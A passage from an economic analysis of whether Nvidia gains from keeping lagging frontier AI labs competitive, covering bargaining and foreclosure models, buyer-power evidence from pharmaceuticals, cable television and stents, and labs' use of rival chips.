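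A supplier also gains less from a laggard when it has plenty of customers besides the frontier labs. Suppose cloud companies would pay 50 for the batch to serve ordinary businesses. The leader then has to pay at least 50 with or without a laggard. The laggard still raises the price from 50 to 60 if it bids against the leader, but it adds nothing as a buyer of last resort at 30, because the supplier could sell to the cloud companies for more.

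These figures understate a laggard's value in one respect. If the laggard gets the chips, it may take customers from the leader, which would put the leader's fallback below zero. Suppose the leader would lose 10 this way. When an outside event could end the talks, the leader's price rises from 55 to 30 + ½(80 − 30 + 10) = 60. The leader is paying partly to keep the chips from its competitor, and it will pay more if the competitor is close enough to do serious damage with them.

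### Selling to both labs

A supplier with two batches can sell to both labs. Economists usually analyse these negotiations with Nash-in-Nash bargaining, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky. The supplier negotiates separately with each lab, and each pair applies Nash's rule to its own deal while taking the other deal as given.

Suppose that each lab pays a lump sum and can earn nothing without the chips. When both have chips, the leader makes a profit of π₁ and the laggard π₂, before paying the supplier. If the talks with the leader fail, the supplier still collects the laggard's fee, so that fee is part of the supplier's income either way and cancels out. What remains to be divided is π₁, and with equal bargaining power the leader pays ½π₁. The laggard likewise pays ½π₂, and the supplier gets

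½(π₁ + π₂).

If competition leaves the labs with profits of 50 and 40, the supplier gets 45, which is more than the 40 it would get from the leader alone. If the labs undercut each other and make only 35 and 25, the supplier gets 30 and would have been better off with one buyer. The supplier's bargaining power doesn't affect this choice, because φ multiplies both sides of the comparison. The supplier prefers two labs exactly when their combined profit exceeds the 80 that the leader would make alone.

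Economists long justified Nash-in-Nash bargaining, usually by assuming that a company sends a separate representative to each negotiation and that these representatives never talk to one another. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, dropped this assumption. In their model, many sellers and buyers exchange offers in alternating rounds, and a firm can use what it learns in one negotiation in all its others. The Nash-in-Nash prices still emerge if the time between offers is short and the firms on each side are substitutes for one another, or at least not strongly complementary. Their proof covers lump-sum payments but excludes some cases in which buyers pay per unit and then compete on price. It therefore fits a multi-year commitment of a fixed sum, which is close to a lump sum, better than an ordinary order priced per chip.

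The assumption that a failed negotiation leaves the other deals unchanged also matters. If the leader got no chips, the laggard would have the market to itself, and the supplier could go back and ask it for more. Collard-Wexler and colleagues cite models of wage bargaining in which all remaining negotiations start afresh after one breaks down. With that rule, the supplier's fallback is 30 when it negotiates with the leader and 40 when it negotiates with the laggard. Let the two fees be t₁ and t₂. When the labs' profits are 35 and 25, equal gains require

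t₁ + t₂ − 30 = 35 − t₁ and t₁ + t₂ − 40 = 25 − t₂.

Each lab then pays 21.7, and the supplier gets 43.3 instead of 30. So it prefers two labs after all, even though together they earn less than the leader would alone. With profits of 50 and 40, it gets 53.3 instead of 45. A supplier that can reopen its contracts when circumstances change has more reason to keep a second lab in business than one with fixed long-term contracts.

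### How similar are the labs' products?

Whether two labs earn more than one depends largely on how similar their products are. Tsoy uses a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and prices adjust until everything sells. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how easily customers can replace one firm's product with the other's. Call a lab's strength, a, the difference between the most that any customer would pay for its product and the cost of providing it. Tsoy's formulas then give the leader an output of

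q₁ = (2a₁ − γa₂) / (4 − γ²)

and a profit proportional to q₁². The same holds for the laggard with the subscripts swapped. For two equally strong labs, combined profit exceeds that of a single lab if γ is below about 0.83.

The next table applies the formula to labs of unequal strength. It shows their combined profit, and therefore the supplier's income under Nash-in-Nash bargaining, relative to the case of a lone leader.

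| Laggard's strength | Moderately similar products (γ = 0.5) | Nearly identical products (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No laggard | 100 | 100 |
| Half the leader's | 94 | 95 |
| Three-quarters of the leader's | 104 | 83 |
| Equal to the leader's | 128 | 95 |

When the labs' products are moderately similar, an even race is clearly best for the supplier, as the second premise requires. When the products are nearly identical, the supplier does best with a lone leader and worst with a laggard that has partly caught up, because that laggard forces the leader to cut prices but makes little profit itself. The supplier might then lose by giving a laggard modest help, even if it would gain from helping the same lab catch up completely.

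Raman and colleagues found that the leading models have converged in user ratings, which suggests that the labs' products are becoming more alike. If so, the supplier's gain from a close race is shrinking. But users may rate two models equally and still prefer one for programming and the other for research, which would make the models poorer substitutes than their ratings suggest.

Splitting profits with the labs also weakens the supplier's motive to help them. If help costs k and raises the labs' combined profit by Δ, a supplier with equal bargaining power receives only half of Δ, so it will refuse to help whenever k is more than that. Tsoy finds that the company providing an AI model may similarly invest too little in safety, because the firms that use the model keep part of the benefit. That result concerns everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks.

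### The case for a single winner

A supplier with more bargaining power loses more when competition between labs reduces their combined profit. In the example where two labs together earn 60 and the leader alone would earn 80, a supplier that gets half of the profit loses 10 by serving both, while one that gets 90% loses 18.

Greater bargaining power also makes the laggard less useful as a fallback. If the supplier gets a share φ in every negotiation, a laggard that values the chips at 60 raises the leader's price by φ(1 − φ) × 60. The increase is 15 when φ is 50%, 5.4 when it is 90%, and zero when it is 100%. A supplier that can dictate its price doesn't need a second buyer to threaten the leader with, and it wants the labs' total profit to be as large as possible.

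The legal scholars Robert Bork and Richard Posner, of the Chicago school of antitrust, made a related argument in the 1970s. They argued that a final product yields only one monopoly profit, and that a company with a monopoly on an essential input can already collect all of it. They were responding to the fear that such a company would use its monopoly to take over its customers' market as well.

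Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of AI services at a price of P, and each unit requires one chip. A chip costs 20 to make, and the labs have no other costs. The supplier and labs together earn the most when the labs sell 40 units at 60 each, for a total profit of 1,600. If many labs compete fiercely, the supplier can charge 60 per chip. The labs then sell 40 units at cost, and the supplier keeps the whole 1,600. It could not earn more by giving the market to one lab, and it might even earn less. Rey and Tirole (2006) point out, when setting out this argument in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, that competing customers can offer more variety and lower costs, and let the supplier compare its favoured customer with others.

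On this view, a supplier has no particular interest in either rivalry or monopoly among labs. It would help a lagging lab that offered something new or cheaper, but let one that merely copied the leader fail.

### A promise that the supplier cannot keep

Hart and Tirole (1990) showed in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that a supplier may be unable to collect the full monopoly profit when it negotiates privately with several buyers. Suppose the supplier wants to sell each of two competing labs 20 chips for 1,200, so that 40 units reach customers at 60 each. Once the second lab has agreed, the supplier and the first lab can secretly agree on 30 chips instead of 20. The price of AI services then falls to 50, but their joint profit from the first lab's sales rises from 800 to 900, after costs of 20 per unit. The second lab, which paid 1,200 for its chips, now earns only 1,000 in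 revenue from them.

The second lab expects this, so it won't pay 1,200. The supplier instead sells each lab 26.7 chips, the amount at which it and either lab can't gain by secretly changing their deal. AI services then cost 46.7, and the supplier earns 1,422 instead of 1,600. It loses more when there are more labs or when their products are more alike. Rey and Tirole compare the supplier to a patent holder who can't promise to stop issuing licences. Each extra licence is profitable to sell but lowers the value of the earlier ones, so nobody will pay much for the first.

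The earlier example with values of 80 and 60 has the same flaw. If the leader pays 55 to be the only buyer, the supplier still has an incentive to sell a second batch to the laggard, which would make 40 from it and pay 20. That sale would reduce the leader's profit to 50, less than the 55 it paid.

This conclusion depends on what each lab believes about its competitor's offer. Rey and Tirole assume that a lab does not change this belief when it receives an unexpected offer itself. The supplier would earn the full 1,600 if each lab instead assumed that its competitor always got the same offer, or if the contracts were public. Labs often announce the size of their data centres, which makes it harder for a supplier to secretly sell a competitor far more chips than expected, but prices and delivery dates are easier to hide.

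A supplier with this problem could commit to one lab by signing an exclusive contract or merging with it. It could also build a reputation for not overselling. Hart and Tirole explain why exclusive contracts are hard to enforce. The buyer can't easily check what the supplier ships to others, third parties may resell the goods, and courts may strike the contract down. The resale problem is severe for AI chips, because a cloud company that buys them for its business customers can rent them to any lab. To honor an exclusive contract with one lab, Nvidia would have to control what cloud companies do with their chips.

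If a rule requires the supplier to offer every lab the same terms, the supplier can no longer secretly undercut its first deal. Rey and Tirole conclude that such a rule can restore the monopoly power it was supposed to limit. Their analysis leaves out other benefits that equal treatment may have.

A chip shortage also solves the supplier's problem, at least temporarily. If factories can make only 40 chips, the supplier can't flood the market even if it is tempted to. Hart and Tirole study scarcity as a separate case, in which a customer merges with a supplier to get the supplier's limited output ahead of competitors. The customers left out earn less and may leave the market, which would hurt the other supplier by leaving it with only one buyer.

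To prevent this, the other supplier may merge with the threatened customer and pay part of its investment costs. This is the closest the theory comes to a supplier supporting a lagging firm, but in the main model the rescuer is typically the less efficient supplier, which needs to keep a customer in business. By analogy, a smaller chipmaker might have a stronger motive than Nvidia to rescue a struggling lab.

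### Rival chips and prices per chip

Two changes to the example can reverse the supplier's preference for a single lab. The first is to add a rival chip. Suppose labs can buy one that costs 40 per unit of computing, twice what the dominant supplier's chip costs to make. In Hart and Tirole's model, each lab must then keep at least the profit it could make by switching. The second change is to have the supplier charge every lab the same public price per chip, so that it no longer takes all of the labs' profit through a fee.

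The table extends the example to more labs, all equally strong and selling the same product.

| Number of labs | Secret deals, no rival chip | Secret deals, rival chip at 40 | One public price per chip, no rival chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 700 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 867 | 1,067 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 880 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 889 | 833 | 1,333 |

If there is no rival chip and the supplier makes secret deals, it does best with one lab. Once there is a rival chip, it does best with three. A single lab could earn 900 by switching to the rival, so the supplier has to leave it that much. With three labs in the market, each could earn only 100 by switching, because the other two would still be selling. Competition between labs lowers their total profit, but it lowers what they could earn by switching by more. A supplier whose chips were indispensable would therefore have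 less reason to want several labs than one with a serious competitor, so the argument's first premise, that labs cannot do without the supplier, weakens its second.

If the supplier charges a single price per chip, it always gains from having another lab as a customer. A single lab would add its own markup to the supplier's, a problem economists call double marginalisation, and would sell only 20 units at 80 each. Competition reduces the labs' markup, so customers buy more AI services and the labs buy more chips. The gain from each additional lab gets smaller, as in the contest models.

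### Competing on quality or on price

The supplier in the model of Qian and colleagues, which sells access to an AI model and not chips, also charges by the unit. Its customers, two competing firms, pay to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and pay again each time someone uses the result. Demand for firm i's product is

dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + λ(qᵢ − qⱼ),

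where p is price, q is quality, and θ and λ measure how readily customers switch to the other firm because of a difference in price or quality. The supplier first sets its fees. The firms then choose how much fine-tuning to buy, and finally they set their own prices.

When quality competition (λ) increases, each firm buys more fine-tuning to avoid losing customers. The supplier's profit always rises, because it sells more fine-tuning and the better products attract more use. When price competition (θ) increases, the firms cut their prices, which also increases use. But a firm with thinner margins gains less from improving its product, so it buys less fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues find that the supplier benefits from price competition as long as quality competition is weak. Above a certain level of λ, more price competition lowers the supplier's profit, because fine-tuning is so expensive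 that the lost fine-tuning sales outweigh the additional use.

The same could happen in the chip market if training compute corresponds to fine-tuning and inference compute to use. A price war between labs would bring in more users, who need more chips, but give the labs less reason to train better models. The supplier would gain or lose depending on which effect was larger. The analogy is loose, however, because a lab can use the same chips for both training and inference. The two firms in the model are also always equally good, so its results apply to a supplier whose evenly matched customers compete harder, not to one whose customers include a lab that has fallen behind.

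### Which case fits the chip market?

The supplier's preference depends on conditions that an outsider can partly check:

- The form of payment. Prices per chip favour several labs, while fees that track a lab's profit favour whatever arrangement makes total profit largest. Nvidia mostly sells hardware through assemblers and cloud companies, which is closer to a price per chip. A stake in a lab's shares would pull the other way, since its value depends on the lab's profit.
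- The quality of rival chips. If labs could switch at moderate cost, competition between them would help the supplier by making switching less profitable. CUDA raises that cost, so it may also reduce Nvidia's need for several labs.
- The similarity of the labs' products. A second lab that reaches new customers adds profit that the supplier can share, whereas one that sells the same thing to the same customers mostly destroys it. Falling prices for comparable models would be a sign of the latter, although prices also fall when costs do.
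- The way labs negotiate. A laggard is worth most if it bids against the leader for the same chips at the same time. If each lab signs its own contract years ahead, or rents from a different cloud company, there may be no such moment.
- The supply of chips. When other customers would gladly take whatever a lab refuses, the supplier already has a good fallback and needs a laggard less. A laggard becomes more valuable if the shortage ends and the supplier has to look for buyers.

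These comparisons hold the supplier's bargaining power constant, which may be their least realistic assumption. A lab that had driven out its competitors would be the only large buyer of chips for frontier models, and might use that position to demand better terms. In the earlier example, two labs earn 60 between them and a lone leader earns 80. If the supplier always gets half of the profit, it gets 30 from the two labs and 40 from the leader. But if the leader could push the supplier's share below 37.5%, the supplier would get less than 30 and would be better off with two labs.

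## Buyer power: when labs can push back

A lab without competitors might force Nvidia to accept a smaller share of the profit, but it would need buyer power, which is a customer's ability to get better terms than the supplier would otherwise offer. In other industries, buyer power comes mainly from having alternative suppliers and much less from being big. Several frontier labs now have alternative suppliers, which weakens the premise that Nvidia controls an input they cannot do without.

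### Four kinds of leverage

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large buyers can hold large sellers in check, an effect he called countervailing power. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) points out that this idea suggested antitrust enforcement might be unnecessary where buyers were big enough. If Galbraith was right, Nvidia's dependence on a few very large customers would itself limit its prices.

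Buyer power includes several kinds of leverage. A lab may get a lower price because its order is large, because it could buy a rival supplier's chips or design its own, or because the supplier would struggle to find another customer for so many chips. Labs often have several of these advantages at once, but not always. A startup whose software runs on any chip can switch to AMD even though its orders are tiny, while a company with a huge order and software that runs only on Nvidia's chips has little leverage besides the size of its order.

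Designing its own chip makes financial sense only for a lab that needs many chips, because the design costs the same however many the lab uses. Suppose a design team costs $2 billion a year and its chip does the same work as Nvidia's for 40% less. The project breaks even if the lab would otherwise spend $5 billion a year on Nvidia's chips. One lab with an annual chip budget of $12 billion would design its own, but three labs with $4 billion each would not. A supplier worried about customers designing their own chips could therefore prefer several medium-sized labs to one giant. The leading labs are probably already too large for this to matter. Even if only a third of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget pays for chips, that is well above the threshold in this example.

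### Antibiotics: size without substitutes

Ellison and Snyder tested Galbraith's idea on the wholesale prices of 132 antibiotics in the United States between January 1992 and August 1996. They compared what drugstore chains (four or more stores) and independents (three or fewer) paid for the same drug, in the same packaging, from the same manufacturer and in the same month. Drugstores of any size mostly have to fill prescriptions as doctors write them, so chains and independents differ in size but hardly at all in their ability to switch.

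Hospitals can switch more easily because they keep a list of approved drugs. If a manufacturer charges too much, they can drop its drug and have their doctors prescribe a similar one. The table gives the average price differences that Ellison and Snyder found.

| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Still on patent | 0.2% more (not significant) | 8% less |
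| Original brand, patent expired | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic, one manufacturer | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Generic, several manufacturers | 0.3% less (not significant) | 15% less |

Large buyers got no size discount on patented drugs, for which a drugstore has no substitute, and very little on other drugs. They got none on generics with several manufacturers, and Ellison and Snyder suggest this is because competition had already pushed those prices close to cost, which left nothing to bargain away.

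The hospitals' discounts do not seem to come from size either. CVS, the largest drugstore chain, had more than 6,200 stores when the paper appeared, and the largest hospital company had about 170 hospitals, yet hospitals paid 7 to 29% less than the chains. The data leave out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to receive, so their true advantage was probably larger. Ellison and Snyder also cite a 2008 inquiry by Britain's Competition Commission, which found that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, for which they could switch suppliers, but not on the suppliers' own brands.

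Hospitals can negotiate lower drug prices than drugstores because they can choose among competing drugs, while drugstores have to stock what doctors prescribe. A lab that can move its work to other chips is like the hospital, and one whose training software depends on CUDA is like the drugstore. The analogy suggests that Nvidia would give its best prices to the labs that depend on it least.

### Cable television: when size helps and when it hurts

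Television is a counterexample. *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016) estimates that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for channels than small ones do. A likely reason is that a channel dropped by Comcast loses millions of households it can't easily reach another way, along with the advertising revenue they bring.

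Buying in bulk can also weaken a customer's bargaining position. *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and Snyder, 1999) shows that buyers gain by merging if each additional buyer adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before, and lose if each adds more. Chipty and Snyder estimated this relationship from cable channels' advertising revenue and found that each additional buyer added more, so a merger would have weakened the cable companies' bargaining position.

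Chips could fit either pattern. Suppose two labs each value a batch of chips at 80 and split the gains from a deal equally with the supplier. In a shortage, other customers would pay 40 for one batch and 20 more for a second. If the labs negotiate separately, the supplier could sell either lab's batch elsewhere for 40, so each lab pays 40 + ½(80 − 40) = 60, or 120 in total. If they negotiate together, the supplier's alternative is to sell both batches elsewhere for 60, so the labs pay 60 + ½(160 − 60) = 110 in total.

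Now suppose there is no shortage, and the supplier's costs are 40 for the first batch and 20 for the second because production gets cheaper with volume. If the labs bargain separately, each bargains over the cheaper, additional batch and pays 20 + ½(80 − 20) = 50, for a total of 100. If they bargain together, they pay 110, as in the first example, because a joint refusal would also save the supplier the cost of the expensive first batch. Merging therefore costs the labs 10 here, whereas it saved them 10 in the first example. A shortage may thus make size more useful to a lab, provided the lab buys so much that the supplier would have to lower its price to sell the chips elsewhere.

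### Stents: the same product at different prices

A supplier may charge different prices for the same product even to buyers of the same size. *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* (Grennan 2011, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013) studied what 96 American hospitals paid for coronary stents, the small metal tubes that keep a patient's artery open, from January 2004 to June 2007. In September 2005, hospitals paid between $2,100 and $3,280 for one popular stent, with an average price of $2,508. A price difference of one standard deviation, $317, came to over $300,000 a year for a hospital of average volume.

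Grennan used changes in price and use to estimate how much each hospital valued each stent, and then worked out how hospitals and manufacturers divided the gains. On a scale from 0, where the manufacturer sells at cost, to 1, where it charges the most that competition allows, the average was 0.33. Hospitals therefore did quite well on average, though some did better than others. A companion paper, *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan 2013), attributes 79% of the price variation to differences in bargaining ability, which include negotiating skill. So even if Nvidia's contracts became public, a low price for a lagging lab would not prove that Nvidia was trying to keep it in the race, because the lab might just have better negotiators.

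Uniform prices sound fairer, and they might be expected to help the hospitals that pay too much. Grennan simulated three versions, with different results for drug-coated stents, the more expensive kind:

| Who sets the uniform price | Change in average price | Change in hospitals' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, without negotiation | +114% | −48% |
| Hospitals negotiate jointly, with average ability | +1.7% | −1.4% |
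| Hospitals negotiate jointly, with the best hospital's ability | −14% | +7.2% |

The figures for prices without negotiation lie far outside the data, and Grennan treats them with caution. The small increase under joint negotiation is more informative. Doctors at different hospitals prefer different brands, so a manufacturer that can set separate prices charges less at hospitals where doctors prefer a competitor. If it must charge everyone the same price, a cut would also reduce its income from hospitals that prefer its own brand, so it competes less. The joint negotiator had to bargain better than about 70% of the individual hospitals to offset this. Goel (2022), in *Price Discrimination and Product Variety*, likewise finds that uniform pricing would raise average prices for implanted defibrillators.

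The same could happen with chips. Suppose one lab can use only Nvidia's chips and will pay up to $40,000 for each, while an equally large lab will switch to a rival if the price exceeds $24,000. Each chip costs $10,000 to make. With separate prices, Nvidia earns $30,000 on each chip it sells to the captive lab and $14,000 on each chip it sells to the other. If a rule requires a single price, Nvidia can charge $24,000 and earn $28,000 by selling one chip to each lab, or charge $40,000 and earn $30,000 by selling one chip to the captive lab alone. It earns more by charging $40,000, so the captive lab saves nothing and the other lab loses its discount.

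### What carries over to chips

A handful of companies buy a large part of Nvidia's output, whereas drug makers and stent makers sell to thousands of buyers. Nvidia could not replace its largest customers overnight, so in this respect the television evidence is more relevant than the antibiotic evidence. But these customers are probably cloud companies and assemblers, and their leverage does not automatically help the labs. *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) studies this problem in the American companies that negotiate drug rebates for insurers. Such middlemen can push back against a monopolist, but their own market power may leave them little incentive to serve those they buy for. A cloud company likewise has little reason to pass on a discount from Nvidia unless another cloud company offers the lab a better deal.

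The shortage of chips weakens most buyers' bargaining position, because a supplier with a queue can sell to someone else if a customer leaves. Rival chips are also a weaker alternative for a lab when their makers have queues of their own. TSMC manufactures chips for Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, so a rival cannot expand quickly unless TSMC has spare capacity.

Under a multiyear contract, a lab has buyer power only when it signs. Grennan and Swanson, in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, examined what happened when hospitals could see what others paid. Hospitals that had been paying high prices for large volumes saved an average of 3.9% on the brands doctors cared about most. Savings on commodities averaged 1.6%. Evidence from stents suggested that existing contracts limited these savings. A lab that discovers in 2027 that it is overpaying may not be able to do much about it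 until the end of the decade.

Such a contract can still help a lab bargain with a different supplier. If the lab has promised to pay Google for capacity whether or not it uses it, running another job there costs almost nothing extra until that capacity is full. The lab then needs Nvidia's chips less and can hold out for a lower price from Nvidia, though it has already given up most of its leverage with Google.

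### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the most established alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on them, so they probably meet most of Google DeepMind's computing needs, although the company does not publish the exact share. Google needed a decade to compete with Nvidia, according to Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst cited by Axios.

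Contrary Research's *Cracks in NVIDIA's Compute Monopoly* (2024) reports that at the end of 2024 Amazon announced a cluster of several hundred thousand of its Trainium chips for Anthropic, with five times the computing power of the lab's existing training system. The order showed that a frontier lab would commit to training on chips from a supplier other than Nvidia. The report also cites Amazon's claim at the time that its chips were 30 to 40% cheaper than Nvidia's H100, but that comparison is out of date because both companies have since released newer chips.

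Google and Amazon rent their chips to outside customers. Meta and Microsoft are also developing chips but, according to Axios in August 2026, do not make them broadly available through a cloud. A lab without its own chip can use a competitor's as a substitute only if the competitor is willing to supply it.

### Anthropic's four kinds of chip

Anthropic has gone furthest in spreading its purchases across suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the company's stock-market prospectus, which describes software that assigns work to Trainium chips, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. Anthropic spent years building this software, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Like the hospitals in the antibiotics study, it can now switch between suppliers.

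The prospectus also gives the best available evidence on a lab's mix of suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic has promised each of its main cloud companies. Forlini also reports a series of deals with SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia GPUs.

| Supplier | Commitment | Share of the four | Probable main chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 31% | TPU |
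| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 28% | Trainium |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 11% | Nvidia |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 30% | Nvidia |

If everything Anthropic buys from Google and Amazon runs on their own chips, those chips account for about 58% of the total. The true share could be lower, since both companies also rent out Nvidia GPUs, or higher, since the SpaceX figure is a maximum. The share is also measured in dollars, and a dollar may buy more computing power on a cheaper chip. The list leaves out $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic alone. If those also use TPUs, the non-Nvidia share rises to about two-thirds. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts all of the company's contracts for TPUs and GPUs at about $800 billion, well above Forlini's total of $542 to $567 billion, so any percentage is rough.

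Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, is financing up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. According to Forlini, Google may provide another $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. A 9% rate isn't generous, but a lab short of cash may value a loan more than a discount. When Nvidia finances a lab, it may only be doing what its competitors do to win an order.

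All this has shifted some of Anthropic's dependence to other companies without eliminating it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, and the prospectus warns that they could serve their own needs first or learn about its plans from its use of compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also sees a weakness in the company's having to pay its suppliers for years when its customers can leave at any time.

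### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI has its own inference chip but, as Axios reports, still relies on Nvidia for training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so the chip could replace at most about that share, and it probably handles far less now. An inference chip would help Anthropic even less. Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

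OpenAI has also turned to AMD. In October 2025 the two companies announced that OpenAI would install AMD chips drawing six gigawatts of power, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's plans at the time also included ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems and ten of its own chips, so AMD accounted for just under a quarter of the three combined. These plans were for several years ahead and show little about the chips OpenAI uses now. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as it met targets that included buying more chips. The shares were in effect a discount, and AMD evidently thought it was worth giving a large one to win a frontier lab as a customer.

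Meta and SpaceXAI appear to have less leverage. Meta designs its own chips, but there is no public data on how much of its frontier training runs on them. SpaceX's data centres run on Nvidia GPUs, including the capacity it rents to Anthropic. Anthropic is one of the labs with more freedom to switch suppliers, yet it now pays SpaceX, one of the most dependent on Nvidia, for access to Nvidia's chips.

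### Huawei and the Chinese market

Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. American export controls and pressure from the Chinese government have limited what Chinese labs can buy from Nvidia. These labs also use older Nvidia chips or rent computing capacity abroad, and no reliable figure exists for the share of any one lab's needs that Huawei meets.

Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Governments have largely made the choice between Nvidia and Huawei for Chinese buyers, so competition from Huawei does little to limit Nvidia's prices at present. If Nvidia returned to the Chinese market, labs there would already have adapted some of their software to Huawei's chips and could demand better terms than before. Huawei could also affect prices elsewhere by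 exporting in large numbers, but it would first have to make enough chips for China.

### Do the alternatives limit Nvidia's price?

The most a lab should pay for an Nvidia chip is roughly

P = m × pᵣ + s,

where pᵣ is the price of a rival chip, m is how many rival chips it takes to do the same work, and s is the cost of switching, spread over the chips the lab replaces. If a rival costs $15,000, does half the work and costs $5,000 per Nvidia chip to switch to, the limit is $35,000. A lab like Anthropic that has already adapted its software has an s near zero, so its limit is $30,000. In a shortage pᵣ rises too. At $20,000, the adapted lab's limit is $40,000, and its years of preparation no longer get it a price below the original $35,000.

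This may be why the alternatives have had so little visible effect on Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, even though several of its largest customers were expanding their use of other chips. The company forecasts a small decline, which could be an early sign of pressure from buyers, but the rising costs that Shilov reports are the simpler explanation. The margin might have been higher still without TPUs and Trainium, but the accounts cannot show this.

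The change in who buys is clearer. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the second group had grown by 195% in a year. Given the growth in total revenue, this implies that hyperscale sales grew by about 71% but fell from roughly 69% of data-centre revenue to 56%. The companies most able to design their own chips have become a smaller part of Nvidia's business, although they are buying far more than before. Some of the shift is unrelated to rival chips, since labs such as OpenAI now also rent from smaller clouds.

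OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman expects the compute shortage to continue whatever happens, which would leave room for both Nvidia and its rivals to grow. Axios also reports that Nvidia could face lower prices and losses on its guarantees if it helps finance more capacity than the market can absorb. The labs' investments in other chips would then give them bargaining power, because a threat to leave is effective only when the supplier needs the sale.

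### Does one supplier control an indispensable input?

The first premise is false if taken literally. Google DeepMind trains leading models on Google's own chips, and Anthropic has committed most of its known spending to companies that offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could not put either lab out of the race by refusing to sell to it.

Nvidia's rivals could not replace its output within a year or two, since they depend on many of the same factories. The labs as a group therefore still need Nvidia, even though some of them could manage without it. OpenAI needs it for training, and SpaceXAI apparently needs it for nearly everything. This gives Nvidia considerable power over prices and over how fast particular labs can grow, but not control over who can compete. The rest of the argument can proceed on this basis, because a supplier can help a lab without being indispensable to it.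 Nvidia's influence is smaller than it would be if every lab depended on it, and it differs from lab to lab.

### A reason to back loyal customers

PitchBook's view that Nvidia doesn't care which lab wins is harder to accept when labs buy different shares of their compute from Nvidia. Suppose the winner will spend $100 billion a year on compute, and the leader buys 40% of its compute from Nvidia while the laggard buys 100%. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, Nvidia's expected annual sales to the winner are 0.8 × $40 billion + 0.2 × $100 billion, or $52 billion. They rise to $70 billion if the labs have equal chances, and to $88 billion if the laggard has an 80% chance.

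In the contest models, the supplier gained little from evening out labs that were already close and nothing from pushing the laggard ahead. Here, its income keeps rising as the loyal lab's chances improve, so Nvidia would help a loyal laggard catch up and keep helping it afterward. If the loyal lab was already ahead, Nvidia would have a reason to widen the gap.

Competition for customers can discourage Nvidia from supporting labs that are behind. In Ellison and Snyder's study of drug prices, hospitals paid less than drugstores because only the hospitals could switch suppliers. By the same logic, Nvidia should offer its lowest prices to Google's cloud and Anthropic, which might place their next orders elsewhere, and charge more to labs that can't switch. If those labs are behind, this pricing would widen the gap. To support them anyway, Nvidia would have to give up income now in the hope of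 larger sales later.

A close race might also move demand towards a part of the chip market that Nvidia does not dominate. Jay Goldberg, an analyst who recommends selling Nvidia's shares, told Axios that labs may train less if AI becomes a commodity and the gap between the best models shrinks. Demand would then shift towards inference, where Nvidia has dozens of competitors.

A lab that depends on Nvidia because it is too small to design its own chip may stop depending on it once Nvidia has helped it grow. Nvidia could reduce this risk by tying its help to the use of its own hardware, for example through loans for GPUs or guarantees for data centres that use them. If Nvidia gave cash without conditions, the lab could spend it on developing its own chip.

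## What counts as propping up, and what Nvidia has done

Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs and has promised to cover up to $105 billion of one lab's rent and power bills if that lab defaults. Most of this help went to OpenAI, which already had more compute than any other lab, so it only weakly supports the premise that Nvidia props up labs that are behind. Nvidia's interest in keeping customers from using rival chips explains more of what it has done.

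### Separating propping up from ordinary business

Help counts as propping up only if the supplier would not have given it without the effect on competition between labs. Suppose the help costs Nvidia k. It brings in v directly, through the value of any shares and the profit on chips the lab then buys. It brings in a further c because a closer race makes other labs buy more. The help is propping up if

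v < k < v + c.

Suppose Nvidia pays $2 billion for shares in a lagging lab that are worth $1.5 billion, and earns $0.3 billion on the chips the lab buys. By itself, the deal loses $0.2 billion. If the leader then feels threatened and buys enough chips to earn Nvidia another $0.5 billion, the deal becomes profitable, but only because of the race. If the shares were worth $1.8 billion, Nvidia would profit even without the leader's extra purchases.

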